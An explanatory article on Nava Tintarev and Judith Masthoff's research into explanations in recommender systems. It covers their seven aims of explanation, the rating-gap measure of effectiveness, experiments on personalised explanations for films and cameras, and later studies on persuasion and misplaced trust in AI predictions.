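# Explanations in recommender systems: the research of Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff

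## What are the seven aims of an explanation, and why tell them apart?

A recommender system is software that predicts which items a person will like and suggests or ranks them. Shops, film services and news sites use such systems to cut a catalogue of thousands down to a screenful, and many add a short explanation to each suggestion. Suppose a film service recommends *Some Like It Hot*, Billy Wilder's comedy of 1959. It could print any of these lines under the title:

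- People whose ratings resemble yours gave this film high marks.
- It is a funny comedy.
- One of the greatest films ever made. Don't miss it!

The line about other people's ratings describes collaborative filtering, which finds users with similar tastes and suggests what they liked. A content-based system instead compares the features of items, so it might suggest Wilder's film to someone who rated *The Apartment* highly, since that is also a Wilder comedy with Jack Lemmon. "It is a funny comedy" would fit either kind of system because it describes only the film. "Don't miss it!" describes very little, but it might get more people to watch the film.

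Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff have argued since 2007 that nobody can say which explanation is best without first saying what it is for. In her inaugural lecture as a professor at Maastricht University, *Whom are you Explaining to, and Why?*, Tintarev (2023) described how she came to the problem. She studied computer science at Uppsala, spent most of a year studying psychology in Australia, and then wrote a doctorate on decision support in recommender systems with Masthoff and Ehud Reiter.

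Researchers had traditionally judged recommender systems by accuracy, meaning how well the predictions matched what users liked. Accuracy is important, but the score would be the same whichever of the three lines appeared under the film.

Tintarev and Masthoff (2007), in *A Survey of Explanations in Recommender Systems*, named seven possible advantages of explaining a recommendation and described how existing measures could test for them. They also considered how users interact with explanations, and how the way recommendations are presented affects what an explanation has to do. An explanation for a list of top picks needs to give only reasons in favour. But the film site MovieLens showed every film with a predicted star rating, including films the user would probably dislike, and a recommender for groups may suggest something one member hates because the others love it. In such cases a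 good explanation has to mention drawbacks too.

### The aims and their measures

The definitions below come from Tintarev and Masthoff's *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (2012). The lines about Wilder's film are illustrations.

| Aim | Definition | A line for *Some Like It Hot* | Usual way to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explain how the system works | "People whose ratings resemble yours gave this film high marks." | Ask users whether they understand the system, or have them describe it and check the description |
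| Scrutability | Allow users to tell the system it is wrong | "You seem to like old films. Not true? Change it here." | Give users something to correct and see whether they manage it |
| Trust | Increase users' confidence in the system | "You have rated few old films, so this is partly a guess." | Questionnaires about confidence and reliance |
| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | "It is a funny comedy, two hours long and in black and white." | Compare users' ratings before and after they try the item |
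| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | "One of the greatest films ever made. Don't miss it!" | Count accepted recommendations, or ask how likely users are to try the item |
| Efficiency | Help users make decisions faster | "Like *The Apartment*, but sillier." | Time the decision, or count the steps to it |
| Satisfaction | Increase the ease of use or enjoyment | "Jack Lemmon in a dress. Enjoy your evening." | Ask users what they liked or preferred |

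Effectiveness is the hardest of these to measure, and Tintarev and Masthoff spend several pages on the candidates. They settle on a procedure that Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney introduced in 2005. A user reads the explanation and rates the item, then tries the item, then rates it again. Subtracting the second rating from the first gives the rating gap:

rating gap = rating after the explanation − rating after trying the item

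If someone expects a five-star film and gets a three-star one, the gap is +2, an overestimation. A negative gap is an underestimation, meaning the film was better than the explanation suggested. The closer the gap is to zero, the more effective the explanation.

Asking people whether an explanation helped them can confuse one aim with another. Other researchers asked users to rate how far they agreed that an explanation helped them predict whether they would enjoy a film. Users may agree because they enjoyed reading the explanation, in which case the rating measures satisfaction. If they have not tried the item yet, the rating may only reflect how much the explanation made them want it, which is persuasiveness.

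Li Chen and Pearl Pu had used a more objective test. They let people choose a product, then showed them the whole catalogue and counted how many switched. Tintarev and Masthoff argue that this test can miss an improvement. Suppose users pick item A without explanations and item B with them, but item C would suit them best. Everyone would switch to C in both cases, so the two versions would score the same even if B were a much better choice than A.

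The rating gap avoids this problem, but it measures how accurate someone's impression of the item is, which is a little different from whether they made a good decision. If an explanation leads someone to expect a dull film and the film is dull, the explanation gets a perfect score whether or not there was anything better to watch.

### Three pairs that are easy to confuse

Transparency and scrutability often occur together, since people who want to correct a system usually need some idea of what it got wrong. But a system can have one without the other, and Tintarev listed "Transparent, not Scrutable" as one of the combinations in her lecture. For example, a service might tell a user that it recommends *Some Like It Hot* because she likes old films, but give her no way to tell it that she watched them all for a college course.

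In *The effects of transparency on trust…* (Cramer, Evers and colleagues, 2008), participants could see why the software suggested each artwork but could not edit those reasons directly. Some worked around this. They had given high ratings to Asian art and noticed Asian themes in the explanations. They did not want only Asian art, so they began to rate it lower than they thought it deserved, which gave the system false information about their taste.

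It is even easier for an explanation to be effective without being transparent. Tintarev and Masthoff give the example "It is a funny comedy." The software may have picked the film purely from other people's ratings, with no data on genre. The sentence then doesn't explain how the system works, but it may still be what someone needs to know to decide whether to watch the film.

People mistake efficiency for effectiveness because both concern decisions. In a 2004 study of a restaurant recommender, Cynthia Thompson and colleagues counted how often users accepted the first restaurant the system offered. Tintarev and Masthoff object that this measures how quickly people decided, but not how good the decision was. A diner can quickly accept the first suggestion and later regret it. The two aims can also conflict, since an explanation that mentions every relevant feature takes longer to read.

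### Explaining the system or justifying the item

Whether the sentence in the comedy example counts as an explanation depends on the definition, and Tintarev and Masthoff use a broad one. They point to a dictionary sense of "explain", to make a thing clear by describing it in detail, and reject the assumption that an explanation must always say why the system recommended something. An item description therefore counts as long as it helps the user judge the item.

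Other authors mark the difference with a separate word, justification, meaning a plausible reason to want the item, which need not reflect how the system chose it. *Justification vs. Transparency* (2023), a paper on a recommender of scientific literature, treats the two as closely related but reserves the term transparency for explanations that expose at least part of the reasoning behind the recommendation. In her lecture, Tintarev showed an explanation that was useful without being fully transparent and noted that people sometimes call this justification.

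Which explanation a user gets may not matter much for choosing a film, but it matters more when the user wants to change what the system does. Someone who reads "It is a funny comedy" may conclude that the software has labelled her a comedy fan, and look for a comedy setting to switch off. If the recommendation came from people with similar ratings, there is no such setting.

### How one aim can help or harm another

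According to Tintarev and Masthoff, effectiveness may increase trust, while persuasiveness may decrease effectiveness, because praise can lead people to choose films they won't enjoy. Transparency could raise or lower trust, depending on what users think of how the system works. If a service admitted that it recommended *Some Like It Hot* because the user once watched a documentary about ukuleles, it would be transparent, but the user might trust it less and stop using it.

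Cramer and colleagues tested the link between transparency and trust directly in an experiment. Their software, CHIP, was a content-based recommender for the collection of the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam. Sixty people rated artworks and then chose six for a short presentation about their taste. For 19 people, each recommendation had a "why?" link, which opened a list of the properties it shared with works they had rated highly, such as the artist or theme. Another 19 saw a percentage for how certain the recommendation was. The remaining 22 saw neither.

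The "why?" link made the system more transparent. People who had it reported a better understanding of the system and also described it more accurately in interviews, which the researchers scored for 21 participants. Checking both was useful because, among those 21 people, perceived and actual understanding were essentially uncorrelated (0.005).

People with the link also accepted more recommendations, with a median of two among their final six artworks, against one in the group with no extra information. Their median trust score was 4.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 without the link, a difference that could easily be chance. The link also did not make people more willing to rely on the system again. The researchers asked everyone to imagine choosing a free print from works they had not yet seen, either by browsing a catalogue for two minutes or by picking from three works that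 the system selected. Ten of the 19 people with the link chose the system, as did 11 of the 22 without it. The percentages had no significant effect on trust or acceptance.

With only about 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest gain in trust. The result is therefore weak evidence that transparency doesn't increase trust, though it is a good reason not to assume that it does. The researchers also dropped from the analysis anyone in the "why?" group who never used the link. This left only people curious enough to click, while the comparison group was not filtered in this way, which may explain some of the difference in accepted recommendations.

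Discussing a different study, Tintarev and Masthoff remark that counting accepted recommendations generally seems to measure persuasiveness, unless users already know the items. By that standard, the median of two accepted recommendations against one shows that the explanations were more convincing. It doesn't show whether people found paintings that suited them better or were simply persuaded by the list of shared properties.

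In a companion paper, *The effects of transparency on perceived and actual competence of a content-based recommender*, Cramer, Wielinga and colleagues (2008) found that users' opinion of the system's competence tracked its actual competence when the system was transparent, but not when it was opaque. If that holds up, transparency helps people trust a recommender about as much as it deserves. It would therefore lower trust in a bad recommender, which is one more reason to treat transparency and trust as separate aims.

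Experiments on scrutability have had less favourable results. For *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (2007), Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues built YourNews, a news recommender that represented each user's interests as a list of weighted keywords. In one version, users could see the list, delete words from it and add their own, and the recommendations changed at once. The other version hid the list. Ten graduate students collected articles on two topics, school shootings and food contamination, using a different version for each.

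The editable version did worse on every objective measure the researchers report, though they had expected it to do better. Of the articles students collected, 75% were relevant with the editable profile and 87% with the hidden one. Students with the editable profile also covered fewer of the main events in their reports, 60% against 75% for food contamination and 71% against 78% for the shootings. More editing was associated with worse recommendations, and deleting keywords seemed to do more damage than adding them. One student deleted 15 keywords and added one, after which only about 30% of the top 20 recommendations were relevant. Two students on the same topic changed nothing and had 94% and 100%.

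The study had only ten students, which limits what one can conclude from it. The correlation between editing and poor results looks very strong for the school topic, but it rests on five people, one of whom made 16 of the 26 edits. Poor recommendations may also have led to the editing, since people who get them have more reason to make changes. Ahn and colleagues suggest that some students may have deleted keywords to get rid of news they had already read, which many of the top recommendations repeated. Because the scores measured relevance and not novelty, they would then fall even though the student got what she wanted. This can't fully explain the poor results, however, because the editable version also left students with less complete reports.

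The students did not seem to notice. On average, they rated their experience with the editable version slightly higher, but none of the differences between the two versions in the questionnaire was statistically significant. The researchers suspect that users could not tell good recommendations from bad ones. If so, a button for reporting mistakes is of limited help to them.

### Choosing the aim first

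Tintarev and Masthoff conclude from conflicts like these that designers should decide on an explanation's main aims before designing or evaluating it. An explanation that does well on one aim may do badly on another, and a team that picks its measure afterwards can nearly always find one that makes the explanation look good. If Cramer and colleagues had reported only the number of accepted artworks, the "why?" link would have looked like a clear success.

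It also isn't realistic to pursue all seven aims at once. Tintarev and Masthoff list 19 evaluations of explanations, in domains such as films, cameras, holidays and restaurants, and none tested more than three of the aims. Ahn and colleagues kept to the spirit of the rule by stating separate hypotheses about performance and user preference, so their results clearly show that the performance hypothesis failed. In their own experiments on personalised explanations, Tintarev and Masthoff aimed for effectiveness and also measured satisfaction, in case one came at the expense of the other.

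## Do personalised explanations help people choose well?

A short explanation has no room for every feature of an item, so a recommender can personalise it by describing the features each user cares about, such as a film's director or its stars. In the four experiments reported in Tintarev and Masthoff's 2012 paper, people usually liked personalised explanations better, but personalisation never made their judgements of items significantly more accurate, and for cameras it made them less accurate. The researchers had expected it to improve both satisfaction and accuracy.

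### Averaging the rating gaps

The experiments measure effectiveness by Bilgic and Mooney's rating gap, the rating before trying an item minus the rating after. A plain average of the gaps across several items can hide large errors, because positive and negative gaps cancel out. Suppose someone gives three films 5, 3 and 6 after reading the explanations, and 3, 5 and 6 after watching them. The gaps are +2, −2 and 0, which average to 0 even though two of the ratings changed by 2 points.

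signed mean = (2 − 2 + 0) / 3 = 0

absolute mean = (2 + 2 + 0) / 3 = 1.33

The signed mean is perfect even though the user badly misjudged two out of three films. Bilgic and Mooney therefore also checked how well the two sets of ratings correlated. Tintarev and Masthoff average the absolute differences, and use the signed mean only to see whether people tended to expect too much or too little.

### The common design

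Participants began by stating their preferences, such as how much they cared about actors, directors or genre, and who their favourites were. The software then picked items at random from a prepared set rather than using a real recommender. Tintarev and Masthoff wanted to test the explanations, not a recommendation algorithm, and they wanted to include some items that people would dislike.

Each participant saw only one of three kinds of explanation:

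- **Baseline**, with no features of the item: "This movie is one of the top 100 movies", according to IMDb, a website where users rate films.
- **Non-personalised, feature-based**: "This movie belongs to the genre(s): Drama. Kasi Lemmons directed this movie."
- **Personalised, feature-based**: "This movie stars Ben Kingsley, Ralph Fiennes and Liam Neeson your favorite actor(s)."

Participants rated how much they thought they would like the item and how good the explanation was, both on seven-point scales. The explanation rating measured satisfaction. They could also answer "no opinion". They then tried the item and rated it again. In the first three experiments, they read Amazon reviews instead of trying the item itself, and people watched the films only in the fourth.

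| Experiment | Explanation | Mean absolute gap | Satisfaction (1–7) | Opt-outs, first rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, 46 people | Baseline | 1.38 | 2.38 | 8.8% |
| | Non-personalised | 1.14 | 2.50 | 7.2% |
| | Personalised | 1.40 | 3.09 | 3.1% |
| Films again, 33 people | Baseline | – | – | 55.6% |
| | Non-personalised | 0.96 | 2.72 | 4.3% |
| | Personalised | 1.33 | 3.31 | 15.2% |
| Cameras, 47 people | Baseline | 1.77 | 2.83 | 23.9% |
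| | Non-personalised | 1.14 | 2.38 | 16.7% |
| | Personalised | 1.88 | 3.27 | 1.6% |
| Short films, 48 people | Baseline | 1.09 | 2.55 | 28.9% |
| | Non-personalised | 1.78 | 3.51 | 7.0% |
| | Personalised | 1.69 | 3.21 | 11.4% |

### What happened in each experiment

*The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2008) had already reported the first experiment separately. In it, 46 people judged ten films each. Non-personalised explanations had the smallest average gap, and about 40% of them led to no gap, but the differences between the groups were not significant. People rated the personalised explanations significantly higher, however. One participant in the non-personalised group had named Stanley Kubrick as a favourite director and was annoyed that the explanation of a Kubrick film did not mention him.

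The comparison had some flaws. Everyone saw the film's cover, and some people judged the film by it. Amazon's genre data contained errors. People given the supposedly non-personalised explanations learned whether a film belonged to one of their preferred genres, so those explanations were partly personalised.

For the repeat, Tintarev and Masthoff removed the covers, entered the genres by hand and took personal preferences out of the non-personalised explanations. They also cut the number of films from ten to three, because the original study had taken about 45 minutes and may have tired people. The gap was again smaller without personalisation, but again the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.14). Satisfaction was higher with personalised explanations, but that difference could also have been due to chance. The only significant difference between the two groups was in opt-outs,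 which were more common with personalisation.

The baseline group in this experiment learned only whether a film was in IMDb's top 250. Seven of its twelve members either clicked through everything in under 90 seconds or dropped out, and the others opted out of more than half of their first ratings. Tintarev and Masthoff left the group out of the main analysis.

Tintarev and Masthoff then wondered whether films were the problem. Participants most often cared about the actors, but a favourite actor can give a bad performance. The next experiment used cameras, whose features are easier to judge objectively, so personalisation should have been more likely to help. The non-personalised explanations always gave the camera's type, brand and price, while the personalised ones gave the participant's three highest-ranked features. The baseline was a bar chart of customer ratings.

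Personalised explanations did worse, with an average gap of 1.88 points against 1.14 for non-personalised ones, and this time the difference was significant. Yet people liked the personalised explanations significantly more and opted out significantly less often. This is the clearest trade-off between effectiveness and satisfaction in the series. A shop that relied on its customers' preference would have chosen the explanations that gave them a less accurate impression of the cameras.

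In the last experiment, 48 people watched up to three short films each, from a set of fifteen that included *The Wrong Trousers* and *Hedgehog in the Fog*. The baseline group, who were told only whether a film was in IMDb's top 50 shorts, had the smallest gap. The difference was significant compared with non-personalised explanations and borderline compared with personalised ones (p = 0.05). But people in the baseline group also opted out significantly more often than the others, and were significantly less satisfied than the non-personalised group. The gap was slightly smaller for personalised explanations than for non-personalised ones (1.69 against 1.78), but the difference is too small to mean much.

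People no longer preferred the personalised explanations either. Tintarev and Masthoff attributed this to unfamiliar names. Many participants had asked to hear about actors, but few knew the actors in these films, and some didn't recognise the directors. For cartoons, the explanations listed the voice cast instead of characters like Bugs Bunny or Gromit. It makes sense that people like personalised explanations only if the information means something to them.

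In this experiment, participants also rated items from the title alone. They opted out of 35.6% of those ratings, but only 15.9% after reading an explanation, a significant drop. Even a very short explanation therefore seems to help people form an opinion. However, some of the drop may have come from being asked a second time, because no group rated the title twice without an explanation in between.

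### Was personalisation really harmful?

Tintarev and Masthoff conclude that personalisation "was in most cases clearly detrimental to effectiveness". "Clearly" is too strong, because non-personalised explanations were significantly better than personalised ones only for cameras. They also did better in the two experiments with full-length films, but those differences could easily be due to chance, and personalised explanations did slightly better for short films.

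The evidence against their original hypothesis is better. In four tests across two domains, personalisation never significantly reduced the gap. Still, each group had only about 15 people, nearly all of them university students or staff, so the tests could have missed a modest benefit. The explanations were also only two or three sentences long. Tintarev and Masthoff call for tests with longer explanations and more varied participants.

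Tintarev and Masthoff suggest that personalisation may have done harm because people got excited about a favourite actor who then turned out to have a minor role. This surely happens, but it would make people expect too much, and on average the personalised group expected too little. Its average signed gap was negative in all four experiments, and the gap of −1.08 for cameras was the largest underestimation in the series.

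Their remark that users may not know what information they need seems more promising. In the personalised camera group, the combination of type, brand and price received only 8% of the votes. Yet those features let people in the other group predict their later ratings best. Price may be a better clue to a camera's quality than weight, even for someone who cares a lot about weight.

### How a small gap can mislead

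The short-film baseline shows what can go wrong with the measure. The explanation got the best score even though people often had no idea what to expect from the film.

One reason is that the average leaves out opt-outs. If every opt-out in that experiment counted as a gap of 3, the baseline's average would rise from 1.09 to about 1.64, still lower than the averages for the non-personalised explanations (1.87) and the personalised ones (1.84). If every opt-out counted as 6, the largest possible gap, the baseline would have the largest average. Tintarev and Masthoff considered both substitutions but rejected them and reported opt-outs separately. Counting an opt-out as 6 treats an honest "no opinion" as worse than a confident mistake, while counting it as 3 may penalise too lightly an explanation that told people too little.

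The camera result holds up better under this test. With opt-outs counted as 3, the non-personalised explanations would still do better than the personalised ones, averaging about 1.45 against 1.90. The two averages would be equal, at about 1.95, only if each opt-out counted as 6.

Ratings in the middle of the scale cause a related problem. Someone who first rates a film 1 or 7 can be wrong by up to 6 points, but someone who rates it 4 can be wrong by at most 3. An explanation that leaves people unsure what to expect therefore has an advantage over one that gives them definite expectations. First ratings in the short-film baseline group clustered around 4.3, with a standard deviation of 0.81, compared with 1.53 in the non-personalised group and 1.26 in the personalised group.

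The final ratings in the two feature-based groups had a standard deviation of almost 1.9. If they roughly followed a bell curve, a person who ignored the explanations and gave every film the group's average final rating would typically have been wrong by about 1.5 points, less than the 1.78 and 1.69 that people managed with the explanations. Nobody could have known the group's average in advance, but the comparison shows how well a completely uninformative answer can score.

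Explanations can also score well on this measure because they are biased in the same direction as the items. If a service offers only much-loved films and prints "You'll love this" under each one, people's ratings before and after watching will mostly agree. The same line would be useless under a random film. Tintarev and Masthoff therefore want researchers to publish the distribution of ratings alongside the gap between the two, and warn that an explanation that works on one set of items may not work on another.

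In the first three experiments, participants read Amazon reviews instead of trying the item before they gave their "after" rating. Amazon's reviews lean positive, so this rating may partly reflect other people's enthusiasm. Reading about a camera also may not tell people how much they would like using it.

Finally, the average gives equal weight to gaps of the same size, but users mind some of them more than others. In an earlier study by Tintarev and Masthoff, people minded a gap between 1 and 3 more than one between 3 and 5, and minded overestimation more than underestimation.

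### Later tests

Researchers have since used versions of the same measure, with mixed results. Gedikli, Ge and Jannach (2011), in *Understanding recommendations by reading the clouds*, showed 19 people clouds of words that other users had attached to a film, with the title hidden. The personalised version used blue for things the user would probably like and red for things they would probably dislike. The average signed gap was −0.08 with the colours and −0.13 without them. This slightly favours personalisation, but the difference was not significant, and positive and negative errors can cancel out in a signed average. A table of keywords, also personalised by weighting them according to the user's tastes, did significantly worse than either cloud, at −0.46, so the presentation may have mattered more than the personalisation.

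Bellini, Schiavone and colleagues (2018) report the strongest contrary result in *Knowledge-aware Autoencoders for Explainable Recommender Sytems*. They recruited 892 volunteers, learned each person's tastes from ratings of at least 15 films, and used trailers in place of the films. Personalised explanations had smaller absolute gaps than non-personalised ones. The best explanations compared two recommended films and listed features that might lead the user to prefer one to the other.

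This study was far larger than any of Tintarev and Masthoff's, and its explanations used much more detailed information about the user. However, its non-personalised explanations listed randomly chosen features, which makes them a weaker baseline than the type, brand and price of a camera. The system also expected users to like the films, and trailers are designed to make films look good. An explanation that raised expectations could therefore have looked accurate for the reason Tintarev and Masthoff warned about.

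*A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020) found only modest effects of personalisation in an earlier study by Gedikli's group. *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems* (Zhong and Negre, 2024) compared six kinds of film explanation using 147 responses and found no significant difference in the signed gap. People thought "This movie is similar to movies you watched before" helped them most, but its average gap was −0.18, compared with −0.02 for a line about the director or actors. Those differences may be noise, but they are another reason not to rely on people's own judgement of whether an explanation helped.

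Few of these studies let people try the item itself. One exception is Sharma and Cosley's *Do Social Explanations Work?* (2013), in which participants rated how likely they were to listen to a recommended musician, then rated the music after hearing it. The two ratings correlated at only 0.17. In Tintarev and Masthoff's first experiment, where people read reviews, the correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.65. The explanations and domains differ too much for a direct comparison, but reading more about an item may well be an easier test than trying it. Even so, *Concentrating on the Impact* (2023) used a full description of the item for the second rating.

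Recent studies have mostly examined explanations written by large language models, and tend to ask people for their impressions. In *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025), Silva and colleagues showed 94 people generic and personalised explanations of film recommendations, written by ChatGPT. Personalisation made the explanations seem more effective when the recommended film was less relevant to the user. In *From latent factors to language* (2025), 326 people each rated three recommended films, with one of three kinds of explanation or with none, and answered one question each on persuasion, trust and satisfaction. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) also relies on five-point ratings of the explanations.

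*Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku, 2026) objectively tested how well people understood explanations, not how well they chose. Its 122 participants read explanations that contained the same sentences in different orders. They answered 86.5% of the questions correctly when the order followed a profile of how they had interpreted earlier texts, compared with 66.0% when it followed another person's profile. This kind of personalisation doesn't depend on users knowing which features they need to hear about, so it might avoid the problem in the camera experiment. To find out, a study would need to have people rate an item after reading the explanation and again after trying the item.

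## Can an explanation persuade without misleading?

An explanation can persuade someone without misleading them if the item turns out to be as good as the explanation made it sound. It is harder to say whether such an explanation is honest. Honesty is not one of Tintarev and Masthoff's seven aims, and it could mean either being faithful to how the system chose the item, which is transparency, or giving an accurate impression of the item, which is effectiveness.

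As "It is a funny comedy" showed, an explanation can be accurate without being transparent. An explanation can also be transparent but misleading. Suppose a service recommends a film because people with similar tastes rated it highly, and tells users so. If those people rate nearly everything highly, the explanation describes the system truthfully but still leads users to expect too much. A designer who checked only that explanations matched the algorithm would miss this problem.

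### Before and after trying the item

In Tintarev and Masthoff's account, persuasion concerns only the first rating, the one a user gives before trying the item. Effectiveness depends on whether that rating survives the trial. To see when the two conflict, it helps to add the rating that the user would have given without any explanation:

persuasion = rating after the explanation − rating without it

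Suppose someone would rate a film 4 out of 7 from its title alone, and an enthusiastic explanation raises this to 6. The persuasion is +2 however good the film is, but the rating gap, the difference between that 6 and their rating after watching, depends on the film.

| Rating after watching | Gap without the explanation | Gap with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | +2 |
| 5 | −1 | +1 |
| 7 | −3 | −1 |

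The explanation misleads people about the film that deserves a 4, but gives them a better idea of the one that deserves a 7. For a film that deserves a 5, halfway between the two first ratings, expectations are equally accurate with or without it. An explanation that raises expectations by two points for every film will therefore make them less accurate for mediocre films and more accurate for excellent ones.

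Research on persuasion often measures what people choose without measuring whether they are later disappointed. Giuseppe Carenini and Johanna Moore found in 2001 that arguments tailored to a house buyer, such as praising the location to someone who cares about location, made people more likely to choose the house. Tintarev and Masthoff point out that it was difficult to tell from that study whether people would have liked the house once they had bought it.

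Explanations written by language models raise the same problem, since a model can argue fluently for almost any film. *From latent factors to language*, the 2025 study of film explanations, included only one question on persuasion, and the answers can't show whether an explanation pointed out a film's real merits or exaggerated them.

Tintarev and Masthoff's experiments contain some evidence that an explanation can change the first rating without making it less accurate. In their first film experiment, some explanations mentioned that a film belonged to a genre the participant liked, and others mentioned a genre the participant disliked. Tintarev and Masthoff expected this positive or negative tone to skew effectiveness, but it correlated significantly only with the first ratings. This makes sense if the genre also affected how much people liked the film in the end.

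The short-film experiment is more useful here because people rated each film from its title, after the explanation, and after watching it. In the group with personalised explanations, the average rating rose from 3.86 to 4.31 and then to 4.93. In the group with non-personalised, feature-based explanations, it rose from 4.12 to 4.45 and then to 4.58. On average, the explanations made people keener on the films and brought their expectations closer to their final opinions.

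These averages leave out opt-outs, which were much more common for titles, so they don't compare exactly the same ratings. Individual judgements were still poor, as the absolute gaps showed. But the average signed gap was negative in every group that Tintarev and Masthoff analysed, across all four experiments, which means people tended to expect too little. Persuasion could therefore help somewhat by raising their expectations.

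### When other people's ratings are too good

The best-known evidence of a conflict comes from a 2000 study in which Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl compared ways of explaining recommendations on MovieLens. People were most likely to want to see a film when the explanation was a chart of how similar users had rated it, with one bar each for good, middling and bad ratings. Tintarev and Masthoff note a weakness in this result: the ratings on MovieLens were mostly positive. The chart may have been persuasive because it nearly always showed mostly good ratings.

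Five years later, Bilgic and Mooney tested whether people's first impressions of books changed after they read more about them online. People who saw this type of chart tended to overestimate the books. The chart can therefore mislead even in a system that relies on similar users' ratings, where it is about as transparent as an explanation can be because it shows the data behind the recommendation.

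Changing the prediction itself can have a similar effect. Dan Cosley and colleagues found in 2003 that altering the predicted rating shown for a film could raise or lower users' own ratings of it. An altered prediction is dishonest in both senses, because it misreports what the system calculated and gives a false impression of the film. The rating gap could also fail to reveal the problem. If an inflated prediction still influences someone's opinion after the film, the second rating will rise along with the first and the gap may stay close to zero.

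Given these results, Tintarev and Masthoff expected the bar chart in their camera experiment to make people overestimate the cameras. The chart summarised customer ratings from Amazon, which were very positive. Of 370 ratings for the 22 cameras, 326 were good, 19 middling and 25 bad.

The overestimation did not appear. People who saw the chart gave the cameras an average first rating of 3.94 out of 7, hardly more than the 3.88 and 3.83 in the groups that read about the cameras' features. After reading reviews, they raised their average to 4.75. The signed gap was −0.77, an underestimation almost identical to the −0.78 for non-personalised explanations.

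Participants' comments suggest why. Some distrusted charts based on only a few ratings. Others were suspicious of unanimous praise, and one wrote that "everybody cannot possibly rate this good, there has to be some opposers." Participants also wanted to know who had rated the cameras, since a beginner and a keen photographer look for different things.

Rosy charts may still mislead people. This chart barely raised the first rating, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a chart does persuade. The second rating was also a poor check on the first, because participants saw a summary of Amazon's ratings and then read reviews on Amazon. If the customers were too enthusiastic, both ratings could have been too high. This can't fully explain why the result differed from Bilgic and Mooney's, because they also used online reviews and did find overestimation. Their chart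 showed the ratings of similar readers, while the camera chart covered all customers, and this may also have contributed to the difference.

Although people can be suspicious of one-sided praise, Tintarev and Masthoff found in an analysis of film reviews on Amazon that users considered negative reviews significantly less helpful than positive ones. A service that used helpfulness votes to choose its explanations would tend to drop the criticism, even though some criticism might make the rest of an explanation more believable.

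### Which mistakes people mind

An explanation can be wrong by being too enthusiastic about an item or not enthusiastic enough. In *Over and underestimation in different product domains* (2008), Tintarev and Masthoff found that users mind overestimation more. They measured how helpful people considered a recommender that had misjudged an item in either direction. The four kinds of product they covered differed in price and in how objectively people could judge them, from light bulbs, which are cheap and easy to judge objectively, to holidays, which are expensive and a matter of taste.

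Mistakes about expensive products, such as holidays, bothered people more than mistakes about cheap ones, such as films, especially when the system overrated the product. Errors also seemed to matter more for products that people could judge objectively, but this was only a trend. One participant said that a wrong suggestion about something subjective, such as a film or a holiday, shouldn't count heavily against a website.

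Errors within the lower half of the scale bothered people most, followed by errors that crossed the middle (from 2 to 4 or back), then errors within the upper half. This is a little surprising, because an error that crosses the middle seems more likely to change what someone buys.

These results measure how helpful people found the system, which may differ from how much harm the error does. People notice when overestimation leads them to buy something they dislike, but they usually never find out when underestimation leads them to skip something they would have enjoyed. A designer who listened only to complaints would therefore hear too little about underestimation. Tintarev and Masthoff point out that it can also reduce trust if users later discover the mistake, and that it loses the shop sales.

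Tintarev and Masthoff accept some persuasion. In their 2012 paper, they argue that "slanted" explanations may be suitable if the slant fits the data, such as when the system gives positive explanations for items it predicts the user will like. This applies above all to a list of top picks, because most of the items should be good for that user. Listing every drawback of an excellent film could put off someone who would have loved it.

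But the argument depends on the system's predictions, and people don't always like the films that the system predicts they will. When a prediction is wrong, a positive slant makes the error worse by giving the user reasons to believe it. Enthusiasm is therefore easiest to justify when the recommender has a good record and the items are cheap, such as films, where a disappointed user loses only an evening.

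### Persuading people to trust the system

A system can also gain users' trust without deserving it. In her lecture, Tintarev asked whether there could be "too much" trust, and referred to two studies with Federico Cau and colleagues. Both studies used tasks with right and wrong answers instead of a conventional recommender, so misplaced trust is easier to detect than it is with film recommendations.

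In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions…* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023), 659 people each identified a handwritten digit, and another 665 each judged whether a review was good, average or bad. Everyone saw an AI system's prediction, and the researchers chose the examples so that half the predictions were wrong. Some people saw only the prediction, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: similar examples, highlights on the important parts of the image or text, or a more rule-like account of the evidence.

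For digits, showing similar examples nearly quadrupled the odds that people agreed with the system. When the system was confident but wrong, the examples also cut the odds of a correct answer to about an eighth of what they were without an explanation. The examples always came from the class the system had predicted. If it mistook a 4 for a 9, people saw three 9s that looked like the digit in front of them.

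The researchers found these examples with a simpler model that used the network's feature weights and matched its predictions on every test image. An explanation can therefore reflect a system's reasoning fairly closely and still persuade people of something false.

For reviews, similar examples nearly tripled the odds that people agreed with the system when it was uncertain, but made no significant difference when it was confident. These results are more mixed than Cau and colleagues suggest when they describe the examples as consistently persuasive. All three kinds of explanation increased agreement with uncertain predictions. The increase did not come from people spotting the correct ones, since across the study they agreed with wrong predictions about reviews about as often as with right ones. The explanations also conveyed little doubt, as people recognised only about 22% of the uncertain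 predictions as uncertain in both tasks.

The other study, *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023), tested a system closer to a recommender, which advised people whether to buy or sell shares. The 184 participants had little or no trading experience. Each made four decisions with an imaginary $100 and was paid 50p for every correct one. Half of the system's predictions were again wrong, but this time the interface showed the system's confidence.

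When the system was confident in its prediction, people made the right decision 52.5% of the time if colours showed how each market indicator had contributed to the prediction, 50.5% if they saw a rule, and 43.0% if they saw similar past examples. When the system was not confident, people did best with no explanation, making the right decision 52.4% of the time. All of these figures are close to or below the 50% expected by chance.

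Cau and colleagues also report that colours and rules made people agree more with wrong predictions when confidence was low. The evidence is weak because neither difference from the group without explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.24 and 0.16). The digit study is much better evidence that an explanation can create too much trust.

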